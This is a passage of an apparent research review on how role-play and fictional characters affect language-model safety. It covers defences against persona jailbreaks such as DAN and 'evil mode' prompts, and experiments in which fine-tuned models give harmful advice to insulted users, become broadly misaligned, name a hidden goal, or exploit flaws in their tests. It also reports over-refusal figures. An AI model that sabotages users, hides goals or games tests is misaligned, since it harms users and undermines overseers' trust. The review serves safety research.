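where π is the probability of the answer y under each prompt, and π_ref is its probability with no system prompt. A pair goes into the "harmful" set if s_unsafe is greater than s_role. Both scores divide by the same quantity, so this amounts to checking whether π_unsafe is greater than π_role. If an answer has a probability of 0.02 when the model plays Gaston and 0.03 when it plays a Gaston without scruples, the answer counts as harmful, however innocent its subject.

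Training then minimises

L = L_CE + λ L_KL.

L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to play the character. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Here it measures how far the model's outputs on the harmful set have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

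The harmful set made up about 41% of the data for Gaston, 40% for Freddy Krueger, 27% for Queen Catherine and 20% for Hawking. It contained Gaston's more abrasive and exaggerated lines, but the Hawking answers in it sounded little like him. Learning to play the role well and staying safe therefore seem to go together for Hawking.

The table gives averages over the ten characters when training could change all the weights. Refusal rates are in per cent.

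| Model | Refusal, original | Refusal, role-play training | Refusal, SaRFT | Role score, original | Role score, role-play training | Role score, SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 21.5 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 19.9 | 28.6 | 28.7 |

SaRFT recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals without visibly lowering the role score. When training changed only a small adapter instead of all the weights, the remaining loss was about 1%.

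Role-specific selection accounted for only about 4 of the 14 points of improvement in Llama's refusal rate. When the researchers replaced Llama's harmful set with a random sample of the same size, the refusal rate was 82.9%. When they drew the sample only from the examples that SaRFT considers harmless, it was 82.3%. The other 10 or so points therefore came from keeping the model near its original behaviour on any part of the data. The selection also helped the role-play score, which was about a point lower with either substitute.

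A method called ROSE, which leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and corrects word choice during generation, brought Llama's refusal rate back to 94.5%, but it kept less than half of the gain in role-play score. SaRFT looks like the better choice for a company that sells characters, and ROSE for one that cares mainly about refusals.

SaRFT trains a separate model for each character, and Zhao and colleagues tested each model as that character. The results therefore don't show how the Hawking model behaves when a user gives it a different role. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and role-play quality, but they don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so part of the recovered refusal rate could be excess caution.

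### The same decision with and without a persona

A general-purpose chat model needs protection against personas that its developer has never seen. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, propose that a persona may change how a model speaks but should not change whether it refuses. For a harmful request q and any persona p, they want

π(safe answer | p, q) ≈ π(safe answer | q).

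Their method, Persona-Invariant Alignment, trains towards this with three terms:

L = L_DPO + α L_SFT + λ L_PIC.

L_DPO uses pairs of answers to the same harmful request, one safe and one not, and makes the safe answer more probable relative to the other. L_SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers to harmless requests, which is meant to stop the model from refusing everything. L_PIC is the new part. It compares the model's output with and without the persona:

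L_PIC = KL( π(·|q) ‖ π(·|p, q) ).

Suppose that a model refuses a request 98% of the time without a persona and 40% of the time as a pirate, and treat refusing and complying as the only two outcomes. The divergence is then

0.98 ln(0.98/0.40) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.60) ≈ 0.81.

If training raises the pirate persona's refusal rate to 90%, the gap between the model's outputs with and without the persona falls to about 0.05. The model could also close the gap by refusing less often without the persona, so the method treats the persona-free output as a fixed target and adjusts only the output with the persona.

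The researchers derive this term from information theory. The mutual information between the persona and the answer can't exceed the average divergence between the answers with a persona and a fixed distribution without one, so shrinking that divergence limits how much the persona can affect the answer. However, the proof needs KL(π(·|p, q) ‖ π(·|q)), and the researchers reversed the order for training because they feared that the original would push the model towards a single stock reply. The proof is therefore a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee the limit for the version they used.

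The training data combined 10,000 answer pairs with personas, 10,000 without, and 15,000 harmless examples, some of which look dangerous. The 100 training personas came from an automated search for descriptions that make a model refuse less often.

Li, Wen and colleagues tested the trained models on unseen personas, which came from a separate search with different starting descriptions and a different target model. Averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate with these personas fell from 60.1% before training to 5.4% after it on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 30.2% to 5.2% on Llama-3.1-8B.

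As with SaRFT, most of the gain came from the simpler part of the method, here training on safe answers to harmful requests in character. Without the consistency term, L_PIC, the rates were already down to 9.9% and 7.2%. Adding the term seems to help, but on Llama two-thirds of the further improvement came from one of the seven sets, a collection of prompts that users had written to get past refusals, and the full method did very slightly worse on two others.

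The training made the models refuse harmless requests somewhat more often. Across five sets of these requests, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 5.4% to 9.1%, compared with 19.7% after ordinary fine-tuning alone. Llama's rose from 12.8% to 17.9%, the highest of the Llama versions tested. Role-play quality hardly changed. On CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark, the average score for staying in character fell from 2.83 to 2.82 for Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 for Llama.

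This is the most direct evidence that a model can keep refusing across roles without playing them worse, but it covers only roles set in a prompt. If a company fine-tuned the protected model on Freddy Krueger's lines, that might undo the training that made it refuse when playing the pirate.

### A safe character as the target

If fine-tuning a model to play a murderer makes it refuse less, fine-tuning it to play someone conscientious might make it refuse more. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) test this in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* with a method called Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning. The method trains a cautious character into the model's weights, whereas a safety-monitor prompt adds one to the context.

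The pipeline begins with a language model, Qwen3-Max, writing a profile of a fictional person who is honest, kind, polite and good at almost every task. The same model then answers about 600 questions as that person. Most come from personality questionnaires and a survey of social values, on the grounds that these distinguish characters better than factual questions do. Qwen3-Max also scores its own answers and regenerates the weak ones.

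The pipeline turns each questionnaire item into an everyday situation, because a model trained only on questionnaires might just learn to fill them in. The statement "I make friends easily" becomes a question about attending a community event in a new neighbourhood. The data also includes 240 harmful requests that the character declines for reasons of its own, such as respect for human dignity. The target model then trains on all the answers with the ordinary fine-tuning loss and without the profile, so that the character no longer depends on a description.

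For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary chat with plain refusals of the same 240 requests. This matched control, which the RoleBench experiments lacked, isolates the effect of the character. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over five tests.

| Model | Before | Plain refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B (base) | 73.6 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
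| Llama3.1-8B (base) | 65.8 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| LRC-4B (base) | 37.2 | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 55.6 | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The safe role did better than plain refusals on three of the four base models, but slightly worse on the two models that had already had instruction and safety training. Pang and colleagues suggest that these two models already have a settled character, which the new one has to displace. Nearly every deployed chat model has had such training, so the results for those two models matter most in practice.

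The researchers also tested what happens when the first words of the answer are already fixed as agreement, so that the model can't open with its usual apology. In this test, the base version of Llama gave unsafe answers 42.6% of the time after training on plain refusals and 16.5% of the time after training with the safe role. A character that explains its values seems to protect more of the answer than a memorised opening does. But the results again differed between the two instruction-tuned models. With the safe role, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave fewer unsafe answers than with plain refusals (1.9% against 6.7%), while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave more (28.6% against 17.2%).

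Needless refusals fell compared with plain refusal training, but they remained common enough to irritate users. On the harmless half of XSTest, Llama fully answered 54.0% of the questions with the safe role and 30.0% without it. Most of the improvement came from the everyday situations, since Llama answered only 34.4% without them. But the situations also raised the average attack success rate on LRC-4B from 2.6% to 18.8%.

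Pang and colleagues also put the safe character's profile in LRC-4B's system prompt instead of training on it. Attacks succeeded 33.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% after training. They conclude that a role trained into the weights is more robust than one in the prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the trained version was also trained on 240 refusals, and training on plain refusals with no character gave an attack success rate of 22.2%.

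The evaluation included harm domains absent from training, but no systematic set of unseen personas. The closest test used jailbreak prompts, many of them role-play prompts like DAN. Llama's rate on this test was 13.7% with the safe role, compared with 30.1% with plain refusals. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rate was 7.2% both before and after training. Pang and colleagues also did not measure role quality, so it is unclear whether a model with such a firmly upright character can still write a convincing villain for a novelist.

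### Sixty-six statements about personality

The proposal that needs the least training data uses no harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) train a model on 66 short statements from a public collection of personality-test items. In the main version, each statement describes the undesirable end of conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability, such as "I insult people". The correct response is always "I do not agree with this statement".

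Simply repeating this would teach a model very little, so the method makes the task harder from inside. It alternates between two steps. In one, it looks for a small change δ to the model's activations that makes the model as likely as possible to agree with the bad statement. In the other, it adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees in spite of that change. Written as a formula, it solves

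min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f(x) + δ, y ),

where f(x) stands for the activations, y is the correct response, θ is the set of trainable weights and ε limits the size of the disturbance. Researchers call this latent adversarial training. The usual version relies on thousands of harmful prompts, 4,947 in the one that Merzouk and colleagues used for comparison, plus about 165,000 harmless examples to repair the model's other abilities.

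After 30 rounds of training, which take minutes on a single graphics processor, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen3-8B was close to zero, both for direct requests and for five automated jailbreak methods. Scores on knowledge, arithmetic and factual accuracy stayed nearly the same. With settings tuned only for Qwen, the method also lowered attack success rates on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, by an average of 82% on Mistral. The usual version of the training did worse on Qwen, but partly because Merzouk and colleagues stopped it early, before it began to damage other abilities.

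The trained Qwen model refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that look toxic, compared with 53% before training and 99% for the usual version. The 13-point increase is a real drawback, but it is far too small to account for the drop in harmful answers.

It is less certain whether personality explains that drop. Merzouk and colleagues repeated the training with the answers reversed, so that the model learned to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones. They also shuffled the answers at random and tried traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art. All these versions eventually brought the attack success rate down to 5% or less, but they greatly reduced general ability. The main version kept at least 19% more of its score on a short knowledge test. Choosing sensible statements therefore seems to limit the loss of general ability, while the fall in harmful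 answers may come largely from the adversarial training itself.

The result also seems to conflict with the steering experiments in *Persona Non Grata*, where pushing a closely related Llama model towards conscientiousness and agreeableness made unsafe answers far more common. Here, training against the opposite of those traits made unsafe answers rarer. One possible explanation is that the model has learned to object rather than to be conscientious, since every correct answer in the main version is an objection. Merzouk and colleagues suggest checking whether the direction the model learns for disagreement matches its refusal direction, which would help test this explanation.

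Their evaluation used a plain system prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant. It did not assign the model a set of personas or measure how well it played a role. Unlike activation capping, the training changes the weights and needs no intervention while the model runs, so it could in principle protect a model in any role. Testing that would mean giving the trained model characters like Gaston and Freddy Krueger, first in a prompt and then by fine-tuning, and counting both how often it gives harmful answers and how often it refuses to play the villain.

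## How characters in training text pass traits to the assistant

Fine-tuning a model on a character's lines trains it to speak as that character. Most people in training text instead appear in someone else's account, such as a novel, a news report or a forum post, and the model only has to predict what they say and do. The assistant can still pick up some of their traits. Researchers call this trait transfer, and because it comes from training, it can appear in conversations unrelated to the original text.

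### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues explain trait transfer with their persona selection model. On their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes several hypotheses about the assistant: it might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples then serve as evidence. When a model trains to give answer y to question x, the personas that would probably give y gain weight and the others lose it. This resembles Bayes' rule:

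new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × P(y | x, persona).

Suppose a model initially gives 99% weight to a careful assistant persona and 1% to a malicious one. The careful persona would write insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. Training on one example of insecure code raises the malicious persona's weight to about 34%, and a second example raises it to about 96%. Real training changes the weights in much smaller steps. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of this view, in which fine-tuning only reweights existing personas.

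One way to predict what a training example will teach the assistant is to ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

By the same reasoning, writing insecure code unasked suggests malice, but writing it at a user's request suggests only obedience. Models trained on examples where the user asks for insecure code do not become harmful in general. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, which limits the damage from bad training examples by adding a request for the bad behavior to the prompt.

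A model can adopt a character's trait from a description alone. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Fiction about AI is a possible source of bad traits in the assistant, because the assistant is an AI and many fictional AIs are villains. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged that goal. They recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data,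 and cite work by Tice and others in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in pretraining made the assistant behave better.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the assistant's character explains. The model may have alien goals of its own and only act the part of the assistant, or it may work like an operating system, which runs the assistant but has no goals. One of their tests counts against the simplest form of the second view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model produced the two about equally often on such inputs. The assistant's preferences had evidently affected text written in the user's voice.

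Marks and colleagues also ask whether models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human example, as it has in chess programs, so the persona account could fit future models less well.

### Helpers who sabotage rude people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether traits can pass to the assistant from stories that have only human characters. The researchers had a language model write short stories about one person asking another for help with an everyday task, such as planning a trip. In the benign stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly becomes abusive, and the helper stays calm but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

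The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories each. Depending on the copy, none, 100 or 2,000 of these were sabotage stories. Each training example was a user's request for a story, followed by the story as the reply. The requests never mentioned sabotage.

They then tested the models as ordinary assistants. Another language model played a user who wanted advice on one of 12 problems that had not appeared in the stories, including insulin doses, a mortgage and an electrical breaker that kept tripping. The user either stayed polite or insulted the assistant once partway through. Each model had 720 conversations of each kind, and a judge checked them for advice that would leave the user worse off.

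After training on 100 sabotage stories, 1.7% of the total, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. With a rude user, GPT-4.1 did so in 0.3% of conversations before training and 0.9% after training on benign stories alone. In the breaker example, a model trained on sabotage stories first gave cautious advice, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the insult.

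In some of the 16%, the model may have withdrawn sound advice only to placate an angry user who seemed to reject it. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult was unrelated to the advice and the user then asked a neutral question. One user, for example, mentions an eight-month-old son and later asks whether to stir banana or honey into his oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism. On this test, the model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the unsafe option, even after an insult. The model trained on 2,000 recommended it in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the scenario.

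The larger set of stories therefore gives much stronger evidence of transfer than the smaller one, at least for GPT-4.1. Kimi-K2.6 gave unsafe recommendations in 3.2 to 21.5% of cases on the fixed test after training on only 100 sabotage stories. But a copy trained only on benign stories also gave them 12.6% of the time in one of the four scenarios, so part of the effect is unrelated to sabotage.

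### A dislike that nobody states

A model could learn the helpers' harmful advice directly from the dialogue. A second experiment put the trait only in the narration. The researchers wrote dialogues in which a helper gives good advice on spreadsheets or comforts someone in trouble, then added descriptions of body language. In some stories the helper reaches eagerly for the keyboard when spreadsheets come up, and in others her fingers stop mid-keystroke. She never says which task she prefers, and the researchers removed stories in which either of two automated judges found an explicit statement of preference.

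Researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of one kind and then asked it to choose between tasks. The table shows the percentage of times it chose the more analytical task. No logic puzzles or comforting films or books had appeared in the stories.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 38 |
| Neutral narration | 43 | 36 |
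| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66 | 61 |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16 | 32 |

The assistant reported a preference that no character had stated, which makes it hard to argue that the model was only repeating phrases. But the wider shift towards analytical tasks was uneven. Stories about liking spreadsheets raised the rate at which the assistant chose logic puzzles by 25 points over neutral stories, while stories about disliking spreadsheets lowered it by only 4.

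### Bees, crows and resemblance

Most fiction contains many characters with conflicting traits, so the researchers next tested which characters' traits the assistant picks up. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half about a helpful, polite character and half about a contrasting one. In the stories, the helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, and the others start talking about crows. The researchers then told the trained assistant not to do something in an ordinary conversation, to see which animal it would mention. They also ran the experiment with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

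When the contrasting character was dismissive and unhelpful, the assistant picked up the helpful character's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. The gap was smallest when the contrasting character was a polite person asking for help, with about 30% for the helpful character's animal and 20% for the polite person's. The more a character resembles the assistant, the more its habits transfer, which the researchers call the affinity effect.

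The model had learned both habits. When the researchers made it dismissive with a system prompt, it mostly talked about the dismissive character's animal instead. Adding more of a character's features to the prompt, such as sarcasm or a closing sentence in French, tended to strengthen that character's habit. A lasting change in the weights can thus stay hidden until a temporary persona in the context brings it out, so a developer who tests only the default assistant could miss it.

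The researchers also used the affinity effect to find out what sort of person the assistant resembles inside the model. They wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, which appeared on a mug, a sweatshirt or a diploma, and filled it in with either an elite university such as Yale or a less selective one such as Middle Tennessee State. Both groups of characters otherwise came from the same stories. GPT-4.1 showed the elite-university characters' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' habit in 21.7%.

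Moral opinions transferred too. In another set of stories, characters argued for prioritising either future generations or people alive today. When the elite characters favoured the future, the trained assistant gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time. The rate was 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random and 21.1% when the elite characters favoured the present.

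A second measure gives weaker evidence that the universities mattered, because training on the debates changed the assistant's choices more than the characters' universities did. When asked to choose between two charities, GPT-4.1 picked the future-focused one 16.3% of the time before training and 69.2% after training on stories with randomly assigned universities. Giving the characters from elite universities the future-focused view raised this only to 71.8%, though giving them the opposite view lowered it to 44.8%.

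It is unclear why a university should matter. The model may give more weight to prestigious sources, but earlier research found that a source's credibility had little effect on whether a model came to treat a claim as true. However, that research trained models on documents about a single claim, while these stories involve two opposing camps. The researchers suggest that the assistant may happen to resemble such graduates because it is an expert on many technical subjects.

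### The conflict with persona selection

According to *Story Imprinting*, these results may conflict with the persona selection model for two reasons. First, a third-person story about a human gives no direct evidence about the assistant's persona. Second, talking about bees when told not to do something is an arbitrary quirk, so pretraining is unlikely to have produced a coherent character with that quirk for training to select.

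The researchers propose a different mechanism, based on similarity between the model's internal states. Training links the model's state just after the trigger, when a helpful person in a story has been told not to do something, to the talk of bees that follows. If an ordinary chat produces a similar enough state, the model produces the same behaviour there. This similarity depends heavily on how the character behaved before the trigger. It seems to depend little on whether the character is human or an AI, since behaviour from stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better in preliminary trials.

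The persona selection model could explain some of this. It allows for training to teach a language model new facts about the assistant, as in the Pangolin experiment. If the language model learns that helpful people talk about bees, and it represents the assistant as a helpful person, the assistant should talk about bees too.

But it would have been hard to predict the result that way in advance. By the logic of inoculation prompting, a user who asks for a story about a saboteur and gets one learns only that the assistant writes stories on request, not that the assistant is a saboteur. To account for the sabotage results, the model needs a further rule for how traits spread between similar characters, and the affinity effect is a first attempt at one.

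### When the assistant's own answers are the bad example

The best-known case of unexpected trait transfer came from training on code, not stories. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without disclosing this to the user. Its answers on subjects unrelated to programming then included calls to enslave humans and malicious advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

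OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong answers in many other areas. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. A reasoning model, o3-mini, became misaligned through reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, and it occasionally described its role as a "bad boy persona" in its chain of thought.

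To find the cause, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The researchers trained the tool on the base model underlying GPT-4o because they hypothesized that the relevant features had formed in pretraining. One feature became notably more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a scheming woman in a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction.

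Adding this direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent. Subtracting it from misaligned models reduced the misalignment, and nearly eliminated it in the model trained on insecure code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's full paper, reports that the jailbreak prompts that activate the feature most are those that try to change the model's understanding of the assistant character. OpenAI gives the DAN prompt as an example. So a temporary prompt and a permanent change to the weights can draw on the same representation of a bad character.

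After only 30 steps of corrective training on 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on OpenAI's test. That test is a set of open-ended questions, so it could miss a habit that depends on a trigger, such as sabotaging users only when they are rude.

### Villains on the web

If these features come from pretraining, it should be possible to find the text that formed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for it. They first produced emergent misalignment in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Between 16.7 and 35.0%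 of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% when the models were trained on good advice in the same fields.

For each feature i, the researchers then compared its average activation Z in the two versions of a model:

Δᵢ = Zᵢ(harmful advice) − Zᵢ(good advice).

Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen, while features for refusal, safety and being an assistant had fallen. One of the features that had risen responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored mode. Steering the aligned version of Gemma 3 27B towards it made 62.1% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Steering towards randomly chosen features had almost no such effect. Strengthening a feature that had fallen could reverse the misalignment. In Llama, raising a feature for claims to be an assistant cut misalignment caused by medical training from 22.9%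 to 1.7%.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. They found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data is not public, so these documents only indicate what kind of text may have formed the features.

Fine-tuning on the villainous documents did not reproduce emergent misalignment. The researchers paired each document with a suitable user prompt and trained three models to reply with the human-written text. The misalignment rate peaked at 4.6%, where 32% of the model's answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the rate to 10.4% on Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of the answers incoherent. Question-answer pairs based on random web pages gave 4.0%, so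 the villainous content made a difference once a language model had turned it into an answer.

The contrast may come from the question-and-answer form or from the wording of model-written text, and Vetter and colleagues could not separate the two. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were not written as answers either, yet models trained on them picked up the characters' traits. But a language model wrote those stories, and their most influential characters resembled the assistant, unlike villains in web text. Training a model on human-written stories about kindly advisers with one bad habit would help show whether transfer depends more on who wrote the story or on how closely the character resembles the assistant.

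### How far the assistant itself moves

Emergent misalignment could mean that every character a model can play has become worse, or that the assistant has moved towards the bad ones. An informal analysis of open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models found signs of both. The researchers computed directions for between 48 and 200 roles in each family, before and after the fine-tuning that caused misalignment. Most of the movement was a single shift shared by all the roles. Beyond that shift, the assistant and the model's default character often moved further than other roles did. Within each family, the most misaligned models were those in which the assistant had moved furthest beyond the other roles.

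The average misalignment of the other roles did not correlate significantly with that of the default character, which also suggests an effect specific to the assistant. But there were only three to five fine-tuned models per family, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful statistical test. A harmlessly fine-tuned control model also showed the shared shift, so the shift alone does not indicate harm. Steering against the shift reduced misalignment in Qwen but not in Llama.

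### Copying the style without the identity

A small set of experiments tested whether a model simply becomes whatever its training text resembles. If so, a student trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude should start to say that it is Claude. The experiments used three writers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three students (versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS). Each writer answered 1,000 ordinary requests while imitating one of the other writers. The prompt either named the model to imitate or showed three unlabelled examples of its answers. The researchers removed explicit mentions of identity and then trained students on the answers, in 36 runs.

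The students learned the imitated style. Their writing moved 10.6 percentage points towards the imitated model, as measured by a classifier that could tell the three writers apart 82% of the time. When stating who they were, they named the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than students whose writer had answered normally, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They named the actual writer 17.7 points more often than students trained on human-written answers did.

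So style and identity can separate in training, and something about the writer seems to survive the imitation. The researchers did not find out what, but it could be a subtle fingerprint in the text or a pattern in the content that the classifier missed.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the 17.7-point figure. Training on human answers sharply reduced how often two of the student models named their own family, which makes that comparison group unusual. GPT-OSS comes from the same company as GPT-4o, so some apparent transfer may reflect the identity GPT-OSS already had. DeepSeek was a partial exception to the main result, since its identity claims shifted clearly towards Claude when Gemini imitated Claude. Most conditions used a single training run. What a model calls itself may also have little to do with how it behaves, and none of the experiments measured refusal.

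### A false belief under one name

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether a trait can attach to a persona's name. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim, for instance about the biochemistry of lipoic acid, and that the claim is false. If the model only predicts what its persona would say, it should repeat the false claim when the system prompt calls it Qwen3 and give the right answer when the prompt calls it Claude. If it acts directly on Qwen3's values, which include honesty, it should give the right answer under any name.

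The model usually repeated a harmless error more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude or there was no prompt. It repeated the error most when told to role-play as Qwen3. But it repeated a myth about the Great Wall of China just as often under the name Claude, and it hardly ever repeated one error about haemoglobin.

The model much less often repeated errors that could hurt the user, such as a false claim about when a toxic nickel compound can form. When the documents were in its context instead of its training data, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not repeat the error as its own.

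The researchers also taught the model facts from 2025 and that Qwen3's knowledge ends in 2024. When asked about those facts, the model refused to answer, saying they were too recent, 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when told to role-play as Qwen3.

They regard this as a negative result because they had thought a much stronger effect plausible. Even the effect they found could have a simpler explanation, which is that the model treats "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents describe, much as it would treat an instruction to play a pirate. They propose training the identity into the weights and repeating the test without a system prompt.

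### Conditions that favour transfer

A character's resemblance to the assistant is the best-supported factor in whether its traits transfer, because *Story Imprinting* found this effect with several kinds of character, in two chat models and a base model. Filtering villains out of training data could therefore miss the more influential characters. A competent, courteous adviser with one bad habit is more likely to pass on traits than a murderer is, and is much harder for a filter to spot.

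The form of the text also matters, though less clearly. All the strong effects came from text that a language model had written to display a particular trait over and over. Human authors rarely write thousands of pages this way, and real training data dilutes any one trait with other material. *Story Imprinting* reports that simple triggered habits survived when the stories were mixed with ordinary chat data. Mixing the stories with text like that used in pretraining substantially weakened transfer in the base model.

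Later training can weaken the traits a model learns from text. The Qwen3 researchers cite an earlier experiment in which documents about Claude exploiting flaws in its tests made a model exploit such flaws more often. Basic post-training reduced this effect but didn't remove it. They also cite work suggesting that stories about good or bad AIs have a small effect compared with reinforcement learning. That makes stories an unreliable way to instil good behaviour, and probably also limits the harm from stories about bad AIs.

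A harmful trait may be more likely to survive safety training if it appears only in response to a trigger. Safety training corrects what the assistant does in the situations that the training covers. If few of those situations include insults, an assistant that turns harmful only when insulted will rarely show behavior that needs correcting. This is a conjecture, since nobody in these studies put a story-trained model through a full round of safety training and then insulted it.

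## Whether simulating another agent changes the model that simulates it

Training a model on stories about saboteurs changes its weights, which can give the assistant some of the saboteurs' habits. A model can also simulate a saboteur without such training, for instance when a user asks it to predict a saboteur's next action or write his messages. This doesn't change the weights, so any effect of the simulation would be limited to the rest of that conversation.

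Simulating another agent can change a standard language model only through the text, because the model computes its activations from its weights and the text in its context. A swindler's message therefore produces the same activations whether the model has just written it or someone has pasted it into the same place. The model can draw on those activations when it returns to answering as the assistant, and the effect depends on how well it keeps the swindler's goals and beliefs separate from the assistant's.

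### Two ways to predict a swindler

Suppose a user asks what a swindler will write to a victim who has begun to doubt him. A model could apply rules about how swindlers behave, for example that they invent a deadline when a victim hesitates. Or it could reason from the swindler's goal and knowledge, work out which message would serve that goal best, and predict that he will send it. According to simulation theory, a view in philosophy and psychology, people understand one another in the second way, by reasoning from the other person's position as if it were their own.

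If language models do this too, a trait could leak in four steps:

1. The model represents the swindler's goal, which is to get the victim's money.
2. It plans towards that goal with the same machinery that it uses for the assistant's tasks.
3. Its activations during the planning therefore resemble those of an assistant that wants the victim's money.
4. Later in the conversation, the assistant draws on these activations without whatever marked them as belonging to the swindler.

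Evidence that models simulate other agents is not by itself evidence of leakage, because a model could take the first three steps every time it reads a crime novel and still be safe, as long as it never takes the fourth.

Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, looked for the resemblance in the third step. They used false-belief stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. Llama-3.1-70B answered 198 of 200 stories correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B answered 196. For each story, the researchers prepared a version that put the model in the character's place ("You fill the pitcher") and left out the unseen swap. They then fitted a matrix W that turns the activations for the original story into those for the "you" version. If the model simulates being Noor, W should pick out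 that simulation.

To test whether the model uses the simulation, they edited its activations while it was answering the question about Noor. The edited activations x̃ minimise

‖Wx̃ − ỹ‖² + α‖x̃ − x‖²,

where x is the original activation vector and ỹ comes from a version in which "you" do see the swap. The first term pushes the simulated belief towards almond milk, and the second keeps the edit small. If the model reads Noor's belief off the simulation, its answer about her should flip from oat to almond. As a control, the researchers aimed the same edit at the version in which "you" miss the swap, which should leave the answer alone.

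After subtracting the control, the edit flipped at most 23% of answers in Llama and 20% in Qwen, compared with the 100% expected from a pure simulator. The test set had only about 40 stories, so 23% is about nine of them. That figure is also the best result from 176 combinations of layer and edit strength, most of which had little or no effect. Both peaks came at layer 75 of 80, where the answer may already have been determined, so the edit could have changed the answer itself instead of a simulated belief. Aoki and Kawahara conclude only that simulation may explain part of how these models reason about minds. A matrix can map one set of activations to another even when the two have little in common, so the result doesn't establish that the model uses the same states for itself and for Noor.

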